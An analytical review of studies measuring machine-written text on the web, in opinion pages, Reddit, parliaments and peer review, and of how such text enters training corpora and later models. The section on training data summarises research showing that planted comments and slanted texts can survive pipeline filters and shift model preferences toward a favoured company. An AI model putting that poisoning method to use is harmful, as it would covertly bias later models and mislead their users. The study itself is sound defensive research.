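In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new pages instead of the whole web. They sampled English pages from the month the Internet Archive first saved them and ran Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. The table shows what each study's figure covers.

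| Study | Pages counted | Machine-written | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a July 2026 crawl | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly archived each month, by mid-2025 | About 35% | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |

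Pew's two figures come from the same crawl and the same detector, and differ only because the second leaves out pages from before ChatGPT. But Pew could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages. Blog posts and news stories probably carry dates more often than shop pages do, so the 35% figure may not apply to recent pages in general.

Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Their figure covers what was new in a typical month in early 2025. Pew's covers everything published since ChatGPT's release and still online in July 2026, including pages from early 2023, when AI use was much rarer. False alarms probably added little to the Dolezal figure, because the same method found almost no machine-written pages before ChatGPT.

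Most of the gap between 10% and 24% must have a cause other than correcting for detector errors, even though such a correction turned 10% into 23% in the example above. Pew counted only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate for those is 33%, so the gap for English is even larger. Their fitted model also implies that Open Pangram catches more than 90% of recent machine-written pages in English, so correcting for the few it misses raises the English figure only slightly, and correcting for false alarms lowers it.

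The definition of a page explains much more. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes login screens, menus and very short posts. About 58% of the pages in the crawls qualified. Including the other pages and counting them all as not machine-written lowers the 33% to about 19%. The researchers estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

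The detector's threshold may account for some of the remaining gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT at Pew's setting and 5.2% at the setting Visokay and colleagues used, so the second setting seems to flag pages more readily. The two teams also extracted text from pages differently.

Correction makes the biggest difference for pages without any English. The fitted model implies a sensitivity of about 56% on recent pages of this kind, so correcting for missed pages nearly doubles the estimate, to 17%. Reasonable changes to the model give estimates from 13% to 18%.

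All three teams used Pangram's detectors, so similar results are not independent confirmation. If those detectors all miss some kinds of machine-written text, such as text from a new model or text that someone has heavily rewritten, every figure in the table will be too low.

### A plateau among new articles

Graphite, a marketing firm, reports that AI's share of new articles has stopped growing. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) examined 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three detectors and generally counted an article as AI-generated only if most of its text was. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in early 2025, and was 49.9% a year later.

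Correcting for detector errors with the formula lowers this estimate only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT, and missed 1.1% of articles that Graphite had generated with three recent models. However, Graphite measured the miss rate only on articles that a model had written from a summary, not on articles that a person had edited afterward, which detectors may miss more often.

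The machine-written share of all public text can keep rising even if the share among new articles stays at half. For example, if a website with 1,000 human-written pages adds 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole site is 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three. The share will keep approaching 50% as long as the site adds pages this way.

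In this example, though, the share rises more slowly each year. Visokay and colleagues found that growth among English pages instead sped up, from 6.7 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 10.8 points a year afterward. A plateau among articles can't explain that by itself. Site owners may be publishing faster, having AI rewrite old pages, or using it for pages that aren't articles, such as product and service descriptions. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI articles because these do badly in search results. If so, the plateau may not extend to pages that don't depend on search traffic.

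### Which sites and languages

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites with PageRank, which counts the links to a site and gives more weight to those from heavily linked sites. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which contains 90% of sites, were machine-written. The figure was 11.6% in the top tier, which contains about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The gap remained almost as large when the researchers compared tiers with the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

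Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of English pages from before 2022 in the top tier and 2.7% in the lowest, so the gap between the tiers would look smaller without correction.

The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. They include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Many such businesses may never have had the time or money to write much for their sites, so some of this text probably did not replace human writing.

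The share also varies by domain type. It was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Pew's uncorrected figures for 2026 are much lower but in nearly the same order, at about 9% for .com, 5% for .org and 1% for both .edu and .gov.

English pages were about twice as likely to be machine-written as pages with no English (32.8% compared with 17.0%). Pages that mixed English with another language were in between, at 20.2%. The figure for pages with no English combines languages as different as French and Japanese, so it doesn't describe any one of them. The pattern was reversed in American newspapers in the summer of 2025, where Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 31% of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, and 8% of those in English. Local bilingual papers may use AI to translate articles, in which case a person may still have made the argument.

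### Places where people argue

Web pages about subjects like roofing contain little argument, so the machine-written share of public argument may not be the same as the 24% for the web as a whole. Estimates for places where people argue are mostly lower, but they are also older or less certain.

The best evidence comes from newspaper opinion pages. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues collected from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.71% of the same papers' news articles. The rate for opinion was highest at the *Post* (5.5%) and lowest at the *Times* (2.9%). Across the three papers, it rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

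Russell and colleagues, who include Pangram employees, tested the detector for false alarms on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. Pangram flagged five, so its specificity on such writing is about 99.9%. The true share in summer 2025 would be 4.5% if Pangram caught every machine-written piece, or 5.6% if it caught 80% of them. About 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate for that summer. The current share is probably higher, given how fast the rate was rising.

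Most of the flagged pieces (86.5%) mixed human and AI text, and the detector doesn't show whether AI supplied a reason or only polished the wording. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives used AI far more than regular columnists, whose rate was below 0.5%. If researchers comparing opinion pages over time find that arguments changed among guests but not among columnists, AI use is the more likely explanation. But the two groups differ in other ways, and newspapers may have changed which guests they invite.

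Estimates for online debate are lower still. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) analyzed nine million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. Discussion communities, including r/politics and r/changemyview, had the lowest rates of machine-written comments of any community type. The highest monthly rate in any of them was 1.28%, in r/politics in September 2023, while a forum for teenagers reached 8.46%.

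La Cava and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed many machine-written comments. But when a detector flags so few texts, a small change in its specificity can greatly change the estimate. If its sensitivity is 40%, the 1.28% flagged in r/politics implies a true share of about 3% at 99.9% specificity, but 0.7% at 99%. The researchers also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, about three-quarters of those they had collected. The machine-written share may be higher or lower among short comments, since people have less reason to use a chatbot for two sentences, but a bot can post thousands of short replies.

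There is no good estimate for debate forums in 2026. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 223,775 comments and found that machine-written ones had not increased faster in communities where people ask for information than in others. That comparison can't show how common machine-written comments are, because it would miss a rise that affected every community equally. In addition, one of the study's two detectors could reliably recognize only comments from GPT-4o.

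In politics, the clearest evidence comes from written texts. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament. They trained a simple classifier on older texts and on versions of them that Gemini and GPT models had written from summaries. They ran it first on whole texts and then on individual paragraphs, in the second case flagging a text if at least one paragraph looked machine-written.

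| Texts | Whole text flagged, before ChatGPT | Whole text flagged, latest | At least one paragraph flagged, before ChatGPT | At least one paragraph flagged, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements (2021 and early 2026) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions (2021–22 and 2025–26) | 0.03% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Checking each paragraph finds more partial AI use, but it also gives a human-written text more chances to be wrongly flagged. The classifier wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the human-written test paragraphs from the UK. At that rate, a human-written statement with 12 paragraphs would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs that the classifier flagged with very high confidence, which reduced false alarms to the levels in the table.

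If the classifier caught every machine-written paragraph, then after correcting for those false alarms, about 13% of recent UK statements and 9% of Swedish motions contain some machine-written text. The true figures are higher if it missed some, such as paragraphs from a model it wasn't trained on, and lower if officials' own style has moved closer to AI's. The Swedish figures are more relevant to argument, because a motion makes a proposal and usually defends it, while many ministerial statements only announce a decision.

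These figures don't apply to speeches. Suvanto and colleagues avoided transcripts because transcripts can contain traces of spontaneous speech, which are hard to make a model imitate when generating training examples. The only earlier study they found on detecting AI in parliamentary texts tested a detector on labeled speeches but didn't estimate how many real speeches were machine-written. Politicians can also add their own remarks when reading out a machine-written speech, so even a reliable detector would need both the prepared text and the transcript to show what came from the model.

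## Finding out whether public argument has changed

Machine-written text can make public argument look less personal even if people write as they did before. Suppose a town newspaper printed 1,000 letters about the library in 2022, and 400 of them drew on the writer's own experience. In 2026 it prints another 1,000, of which people wrote 700 and machines wrote 300. If 40% of the human-written letters still draw on the writer's experience, that makes 280. If 5% of the machine-written letters mention someone's experience, that adds 15. The total is 295, so the overall share has fallen from 40% to 29.5%.

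Counts from before and after ChatGPT's release are not enough to rule out a composition effect like this. Researchers can also look at the earlier trend, discard machine-written texts, follow the same authors, or compare groups with different exposure to LLMs, but each method rules out only some explanations.

### Separating new text from new habits

An interrupted time series checks whether a trend changed at a particular date. Researchers fit a model such as

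y = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T)

where y is the share of personal letters at time t, T is the date of ChatGPT's release, and A is 0 before that date and 1 afterward. The old trend is b, any sudden jump is c, and any change in the slope is d. If the share had been falling by one point a year before 2022, the old trend alone would bring it to 36% by 2026, so only 6.5 points of the fall to 29.5% would be new.

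Earlier trends can easily be mistaken for effects of LLMs. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to guess authors' native languages from research abstracts. The better model's accuracy fell from 73% for papers up to 2015 to 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of this apparent homogenization had happened by the 2016–2022 period, when neural machine translation became widely available. The further drop after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance, although with 400 abstracts per period the study could have missed a modest real decline.

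Even a clear break in the trend doesn't show that people changed, because a large influx of machine-written letters would produce the same break. Researchers can discard the letters a detector flags, but in the example above, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written letters still leaves 60 of them in the sample. Personal letters then make up 283 of the remaining 760, or 37%, so people still seem to have changed slightly.

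Even a perfect detector can mislead researchers, because the people who start using a model may have argued differently from the beginning. Suppose the same 1,000 people each write one letter in 2022 and one in 2026, and 400 of the 2022 letters draw on personal experience. The 300 people who later switch to a model wrote only 60 of those 400, while the other 700 people wrote 340, or 49% of their own letters. When researchers discard the machine-written letters from 2026, the share of personal letters appears to rise from 40% to 49%, even though the 700 people still writing their own letters argue as they did before.

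Following the same authors solves this second problem, since those 700 people wrote personally 49% of the time in both years. The ten reporters Russell and colleagues tracked show that it doesn't solve the first, so researchers also need work the authors wrote unaided.

The fourth method compares groups. Suppose one newspaper bans AI and another allows it. If the share of columns that include personal experience falls from 42% to 40% at the first paper and from 40% to 34% at the second, it has fallen four points more at the second. Anything that affected both papers equally, such as a dull election, cancels out. But columnists at the first paper still read other people's AI-written columns and may imitate them, so the comparison can understate AI's total effect.

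### Words and phrases

The most plentiful evidence is about wording. The Pew Research Center counted constructions like "not just X but Y" on English webpages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 1.88 in the second half, reached 2.72 in late 2025, then fell to 2.36 in 2026. Em dashes nearly doubled over the same period, from 5.8 to 11.2.

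Machine-written pages could account for the whole increase, even if people's own writing hasn't changed. About 35% of such pages were machine-written by July 2026. If people still used the construction 0.87 times per 10,000 words, machine-written pages would have to use it about 5.1 times to bring the overall rate to 2.36. That sixfold difference is plausible, since Bestvater and colleagues report that some phrases appear at much higher rates in AI-generated text. A simple next step would be to repeat the count on unflagged pages alone. The count also leaves out pages from before ChatGPT, so it has no baseline from that period.

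In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek looked for similar changes in news. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and people used it in 16. For each language, he then tracked the 20 words the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that people and the model used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, including English (up 25.5%), but less common in Persian, Japanese and Korean, among others.

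The comparison words make a general drift in the news an unlikely explanation. But the collection's mix of news sites varies from year to year, and it doesn't record which site each sentence came from. If it gained business sites in 2023, "innovative" would become more common even if no journalist's writing had changed.

Papers from a single conference are a steadier source of text. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and fell to 0.06 by 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. In 2024 these words were almost as common in papers that never mention language models as in those that do, so quotations from chatbots can't explain the rise.

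Kosch and colleagues argue that LLMs accelerated a change that had already begun. Words in CHI papers started getting longer in 2021 or 2022, but the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. The average word grew by about 0.1 letters between 2020 and 2023, then by 0.4 letters between 2023 and 2026. Vocabulary also became more varied.

The researchers also counted hedging words such as "may" and "suggest", which are more closely related to argument than their other measures. These words appeared 96 times per 10,000 words in 2023 and 100 times in 2026, well within their usual range over four decades. This is mild evidence that the papers have not adopted the models' cautious wording. However, a word count doesn't distinguish hedging a main claim from hedging a minor one. The number of papers also almost doubled between 2023 and 2026, and because the researchers didn't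 follow the same authors over time, they couldn't tell whether people had changed how they write or different people were writing.

### Differences in style

Sourati and colleagues, whose rewriting experiment appears in an earlier section, also tested whether writing styles have converged. Their time series includes about 778,000 of the project's more than 880,000 texts. For each month, they measured how much the texts varied in complexity, which depended mostly on vocabulary. They then fitted an interrupted time series and tested whether the rate of AI use in earlier months helped predict later variation.

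| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Change in trend afterward | Does earlier AI use help predict the differences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories, 2018 to November 2024 | No clear trend | None clear | Differences shrank faster (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Computer science abstracts, 2018 to November 2024 | Shrinking | None clear | Differences shrank faster (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.036) |
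| Local news on Patch, 2018 to November 2023 | Growing slightly | Sharp drop (p < 0.001) | Differences began to shrink (p = 0.049) | Not clearly (p = 0.114) |

The change in trend is good evidence of convergence, particularly for the abstracts, where differences shrank nearly three times as fast after the release as before it. The sudden drop at Patch is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, which few local reporters could have used in its first weeks. But with only a year of data after the release, it is hard to tell a sudden drop from a rapid decline with this model.

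The prediction tests are weaker. The researchers' procedure set the Reddit test to look back 20 months, which required estimating 41 parameters from 62 months of data. The Patch test also looked back 20 months, although its data end only 12 months after the release. It could hardly have detected a delayed effect, so finding none doesn't show that newsrooms resisted the trend.

Each month's figure includes machine-written texts, so the results can't show whether people's own styles converged. Composition can even push variety in the opposite direction from what one would expect. If a share p of texts is machine-written, then

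total variance = (1 − p) × human variance + p × machine variance + p(1 − p) × (difference in averages)²

Suppose human texts have a variance of 100 and machine-written texts a variance of 50, and their averages are 10 points apart. If 20% of the texts are machine-written, the total variance is 80 + 10 + 16 = 106. The texts as a whole now vary more, even though the machine-written texts are more alike than the human ones and no person has changed.

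### Writers who move away from the models

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) followed 2,100 people who wrote on Discord, a chat platform, both before and after November 2022. The study balanced the kinds of communities between the two periods so that a shift from gaming to technology would not be mistaken for a change in style.

To measure how typical a text was of the LLM era, the researchers compared how well two models predicted it. They used GPT-2, which was trained only on text from before 2022, and the much newer Llama 3. Text that only Llama 3 predicted well counted as closer to AI style. Software then grouped the writers by how they had changed. About 18% had moved toward AI style, and 21% had stayed distant from it or moved away. Another 41% had changed their style moderately while writing more about AI, and the rest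 fit no group.

On average, the AI-style score rose 23% by mid-2023 and then fell 18% from its peak, which would bring it almost back to where it started. Doshi and Li suggest that people began to avoid sounding like AI once readers looked down on it. The use of "delve" in CHI papers also rose and then fell, which fits this explanation.

But the training data for this version of Llama 3 ends in March 2023, so the model should predict chat about the games and news of early 2023 better than chat about later events. That could produce the same rise and fall. Some writers would also seem to move away from AI style by chance between any two periods. Sorting the same people by their changes between early 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would show how many are classed as "resisting" without having been exposed to its style. The study is a good reason to examine individual writers, but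 weak evidence that a fifth of them are resisting.

### Six hypotheses about the web

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that 35% of new English webpages were machine-written by mid-2025. They also tested six common worries about how AI text affects the web. They turned each worry into a measurement, calculated it for every monthly sample from August 2022 to May 2025, and correlated it with that month's level of AI text. They then asked US adults whether they agreed with each worry.

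| As AI text becomes more common | Measure | Correlation | US adults who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints become less varied | Similarity of semantic embeddings | 0.47 (p = 0.004) | 61% |
| False statements become more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 (p = 0.27) | 75% |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) | 72% |
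| Pages link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words (a fall would support the worry) | −0.12 (p = 0.48) | 70% |
| Pages become longer and emptier | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) | 61% |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 (p = 0.17) | 83% |

The 75% contains a possible error, since the three shares reported for that question add up to 110%.

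Only the first and third worries had statistically significant support. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones were (0.070 vs. 0.053), and their average positive-sentiment score was 107% higher (0.70 vs. 0.34).

The other four results are less reassuring than they seem. With 33 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.24 for style is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. That range includes 0.47, the correlation that counted as support for the worry about ideas, so the study can't establish that ideas converged while styles did not. The accuracy test is even weaker. Its 50 fact-checkers each took claims from five pages, so it covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. A single page full of errors could change a month's result considerably.

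### What 33 months of correlation can show

AI text became more common through most of this period. Anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same months will correlate with it, even if AI didn't cause the change. If the Internet Archive, which supplied the pages, gradually saved more small shops' sites and fewer news sites, the average page in the sample would become more cheerful and AI would appear to be the cause. The researchers designed their sampling to limit such drift, but sampling can't remove real changes in what people publish.

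Neighboring months also resemble each other, so 33 months contain less information than 33 independent measurements. Suppose each month's AI level correlates at 0.9 with the previous month's, and each month's similarity at 0.5. A standard correction gives

33 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 12.5

independent months, and the p-value for a correlation of 0.47 rises from below 0.01 to about 0.11. Correlating the changes from one month to the next would be a better test, because a shared trend would then have much less influence.

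The direct comparison between machine-written and human-written pages is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the trend. Positive sentiment averages 0.34 on human-written pages and 0.70 on machine-written ones. If 35% of new pages were machine-written, the average across all new pages would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47 (0.65 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.70), even if people hadn't changed.

Average similarity across the whole web rises by less than the 33%. When 35% of pages are machine-written, only 12% of pairs are both machine-written, 42% are both human-written, and the rest are mixed. If the similarity of mixed pairs is halfway between that of the other two kinds, the average rises by about 12%.

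Neither comparison shows what the same pages would have been like without AI. Many machine-written pages belong to small businesses, and a dog-walking service would describe itself cheerfully with or without ChatGPT. Two roofers' pages are also similar in meaning because both are about roofs. The result is decent evidence that AI text makes the web more uniform and upbeat, but little evidence of whether the range of opinions on any one question has narrowed. Comparing pages about the same question would test that much more directly.

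### Different reasons in peer review

Reviews of scientific papers do allow such a comparison, because several people judge the same work and give their reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. According to Pangram's detector, LLMs wrote 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human-written and one fully machine-written review, then used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review.

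The reasons differed considerably. About 17% of the human reviews praised a paper's clarity, and machine-written reviews were 32% less likely to do so (about 12%). People were 58% more likely to criticize a lack of clarity and 32% more likely to discuss the relevance of the research. Machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. In the terms of the library letter, the models changed the support for a verdict as well as its wording.

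Machine writing may also have changed the reviews' verdicts, but not by much. According to the paper's abstract, machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in its results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points.

The two sets of reviews may not be comparable, depending on how the researchers chose them. According to the methods section, every paper has one review of each kind. If so, differences in paper quality can't explain why the machine-written reviews scored higher. But according to a figure caption, the reviews were chosen because they were all about LLM research. That rule alone would allow one set to cover better papers than the other.

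Matching the papers also doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Someone who has a chatbot write a review may be busier or less expert than someone who writes it themselves. Even without the chatbot, such a reviewer might have given a higher score and said little about clarity, having not read the paper closely enough to judge it. To separate the tool's effect from these differences, a conference could randomly assign volunteers to write with a model or alone.

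Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that LLMs have begun to change the criteria researchers use to judge science. The reviews do show different criteria, but the machine-written ones could account for the entire difference. If reviewers who write for themselves still praise clarity 17% of the time, a 21% share of machine-written reviews lowers the overall rate only to about 16%. Comparing human-written reviews from 2022 and 2026, preferably by the same reviewers, would show whether people's own criteria have changed. The distinction may matter little to a paper's authors, since a machine-written review counts toward the decision either way.

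### Coding the arguments themselves

None of these studies tracks over time how often people support a claim with a particular case, concede a point, commit a fallacy or draw on their own experience. The work on peer reviews comes closest, but it compares two kinds of review in a single year. There is good evidence that some of the text from forums, opinion pages, parliaments and public consultations is now machine-written, but so far no comparable evidence that people there argue differently.

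Such a study could use public comments on US regulations. Agencies revise some rules every year, such as those on Medicare payments, and publish the comments they receive. Researchers could sample comments from 2016 to 2026 and have coders classify the reasons in each one without seeing its date. Classifying fallacies and concessions would take particular care, because coders disagree about them more than about whether a writer mentions her own illness.

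Earlier results can be used to estimate how much machine-written claims alone would change public argument. In the DOCKET comparison, appeals to experience made up 5.8% of human claims and 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's. If a quarter of all claims are now machine-written, the overall rate should fall to 0.75 × 5.8% + 0.25 × 0.8%, or about 4.6%, even if people argue as they always have. A fall to 4% would mean that the human rate had also dropped, to about 5.1%.

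These differences are small, so a study would need about 5,000 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 5.8% to 4.6%. Confirming that the human rate had dropped to 5.1% would take about 15,000 human-written claims from each. The true numbers would be higher, since claims in the same comment are not independent. DOCKET contains more than 43,000 human claims, so a study of this size is feasible.

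Regular newspaper columnists may be easier to study, since the detector that Russell and colleagues used flagged hardly any of the columnists' work. Many columnists have written every week since long before ChatGPT, so researchers could follow the same people through text that is almost all their own. If columnists now concede more or tell fewer personal stories, a change in who or what wrote the text could explain very little of the difference. Researchers would still have to account for each year's news and for the columnists growing older.

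## Following machine-written argument into later models

About 24% of webpages with a substantial amount of text were machine-written in August 2026. The share in next year's training data may differ, because each step in preparing that data can raise or lower it. Developers discard most of a crawl, repeat some of what remains and add text from other sources, including text they generate themselves.

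### From webpage to training text

Suppose a local news site publishes a letter about opening the library on Sundays, and a reader comments on it. A crawler saves the page's code, including menus and ads, so developers first have to extract the readable text. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes the usual first steps for a family of public corpora. The developers downloaded nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots, removed adult sites, extracted the text and ran software to identify its language. The software classified about 40% of the documents as English.

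The next step is deduplication, which removes near-identical pages. It matches wording, so it can reduce 50 copies of a form letter to one but keeps all 50 letters if they give the same reason in different words.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024), which describes how the company built a 15-trillion-token corpus, explains why more deduplication isn't always better. The team first removed every page that resembled one in a more recent crawl, which cut the oldest crawls by more than 90%. For one crawl from 2013, a model trained on the 10% they kept did worse than one trained on the 90% they removed. The pages they kept contained more ads and keyword lists. The team then deduplicated each crawl separately, so a letter that stays online for years can enter the corpus many more times than a new one.

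Finally, filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or apparently of low quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how many reader comments get through this processing. To test whether propagandists could reach a model by posting under articles, they inserted comments into saved copies of pages, which avoided spamming real sites. Extraction preserved 72% of the inserted comments. Of those pages, 29% passed the basic rules, 40% of those that passed also passed the English filter, and 47% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. The rate was slightly higher, at 7.2%, for pages with their original comments.

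On these figures, the comment about the library has roughly a 5% chance of reaching the corpus once a crawler has saved the page. The filters keep or discard whole pages, so whether the comment is included probably depends more on the letter above it than on what the commenter wrote.

### What quality filters keep

Models now supply many of the examples used to train quality filters. Hugging Face had Llama 3 score about 500,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the scores. Removing every page that scored below 3 out of 5 cut the corpus by 92%. Of the 200,000 examples of good text used for *GneissWeb* (2025), 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts and other documents written by a model. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the filter for DCLM, another public corpus, was also trained with model-generated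 text as the good examples and ordinary webpages as the bad ones.

A filter trained this way may learn to score textbooks above ads, or it may learn to give higher scores to a model's style. In the second case, it would score "It is vital that the library remain accessible on Sundays" above "Keep the library open on Sundays". Researchers could test for this by having the filter score pairs of letters that make the same case, one written by a person and one rewritten by a model.

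In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, had 35 models write comments on the same videos, and joined the comments into longer documents. They then applied filters like those developers use, including one that removes documents too close in meaning. Human comments passed the filters most often, along with comments from a group of models that each wrote from a different angle. Comments from a single model passed less often.

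This is evidence that varied text does better under such filters, and against the idea that the filters simply favor machine-written text. But the angles came from grouping the human comments, so the successful models had information about what people had discussed. The filters also tend to favor structured, informative text, so newspaper columns might fare differently from YouTube comments.

Quality filters can't reliably identify where text came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in mazes of automatically generated nonsense. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of these pages, and a search of 443 million documents in the real corpus found one such page. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.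 If some nonsense gets through, fluent machine-written argument should pass much more easily.

### Why the crawl and the corpus differ

Suppose a share p of the documents in a crawl is machine-written, and the filters keep a fraction kₘ of those documents and a fraction kₕ of the human-written ones. Then

machine-written share after filtering = p·kₘ / [p·kₘ + (1 − p)·kₕ]

If p is 24% and machine-written documents are twice as likely to survive, their share rises to 39%. If they are half as likely to survive, it falls to 14%.

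Developers also combine crawls from different years. If the latest crawl is 24% machine-written and nine older ones are each 2%, an equal mixture of all ten is 4.2% machine-written. Giving more weight to sites that many others link to, where machine-written text is less common, would lower the share further. Visokay and colleagues note that the effect on later models depends on this weighting.

Synthetic data can outweigh all of these choices. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a model to rewrite low-quality documents that filters had discarded, then mixed the result with ordinary web text in equal amounts. If 4.2% of the web text is machine-written, about 52% of the mixture is. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also used rewriting, partly because model-based filters had been discarding about 90% of the data.

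Rewriting can change an argument's wording while keeping its claims. When Graf and colleagues put planted claims through this kind of rewriting, about two-thirds survived in a meaningful form. A person's claim can therefore reach the next model in an earlier model's wording, even if nobody used AI to write the original page.

### Whether later models inherit the patterns

Text in Common Crawl began to look more like ChatGPT's writing soon after ChatGPT was released. Hugging Face counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their combined frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, then rose steeply. The team also trained two small models on each of 96 crawls, and those trained on the most recent crawls did well on standard benchmarks. This suggests that the added machine-written text did no serious harm to small models, but the benchmarks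 don't measure whether the models write like ChatGPT.

Researchers could use the same design to test inheritance directly, by training one model on each crawl and asking them all to complete the same arguments. Because the news also changes between crawls, they would need a second model for each recent crawl, trained without the pages a detector flags as machine-written.

In theory, later models will almost certainly inherit some patterns from machine-written argument, because training a model to predict text teaches it how often those patterns appear. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that even a model without the capacity to match these frequencies exactly will come as close as it can. If more published letters propose a trial period for Sunday opening, the next model should give that proposal a higher probability, at least before any further training.

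Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text changes a model. For each of three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short texts that favored one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They mixed 40 of the texts into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used the other 20 to test which company's name the models gave a higher probability. The models shifted clearly toward the favored company.

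Much of the shift disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions on data without planted text. The smallest models kept about 40% of the effect, but those with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Developers may therefore erase some inherited patterns without trying to. However, preference training could strengthen a pattern that the evaluators already favor, and they seem to favor common arguments.

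The experiment also repeated its planted texts many times. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate tested, one planted token in 100,000, amounts to about 520,000 planted tokens. If each of the 40 texts was about 50 tokens long, the model saw each one roughly 260 times. This repetition is more like a copied slogan than a habit of argument spread across thousands of different essays.

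### How rare arguments can disappear by chance

Riis also shows how text can lose variety even if no one prefers common forms. Suppose a word has a share μ of a corpus. A model generates a batch of M words at random from the corpus's own frequencies, and the batch replaces a fraction α of the corpus. The new share is

(1 − α)μ + αK/M

where K is the number of times the word appears in the batch. On average K/M equals μ, so the word's expected share stays constant. But the chance that a word with share p is missing from the batch altogether is (1 − p)^M.

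If an argument appears in one essay in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 new essays that include it at the same rate, one of them will contain it on average. But the chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that more than one does.

If the new essays replace all the old ones, an argument missing from the batch is gone for good. After enough rounds, every argument appears in either all the essays or none. Since its expected share never changes, our argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in all of them. If each batch replaces only half the corpus, an argument that misses one batch loses only half its share and may recover in the next.

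Larger batches make chance losses much rarer. With 10,000 essays instead of 1,000, the probability that the argument is missing falls from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. Training corpora are far larger, but they may contain only a few essays on a narrow question such as a town library's hours.

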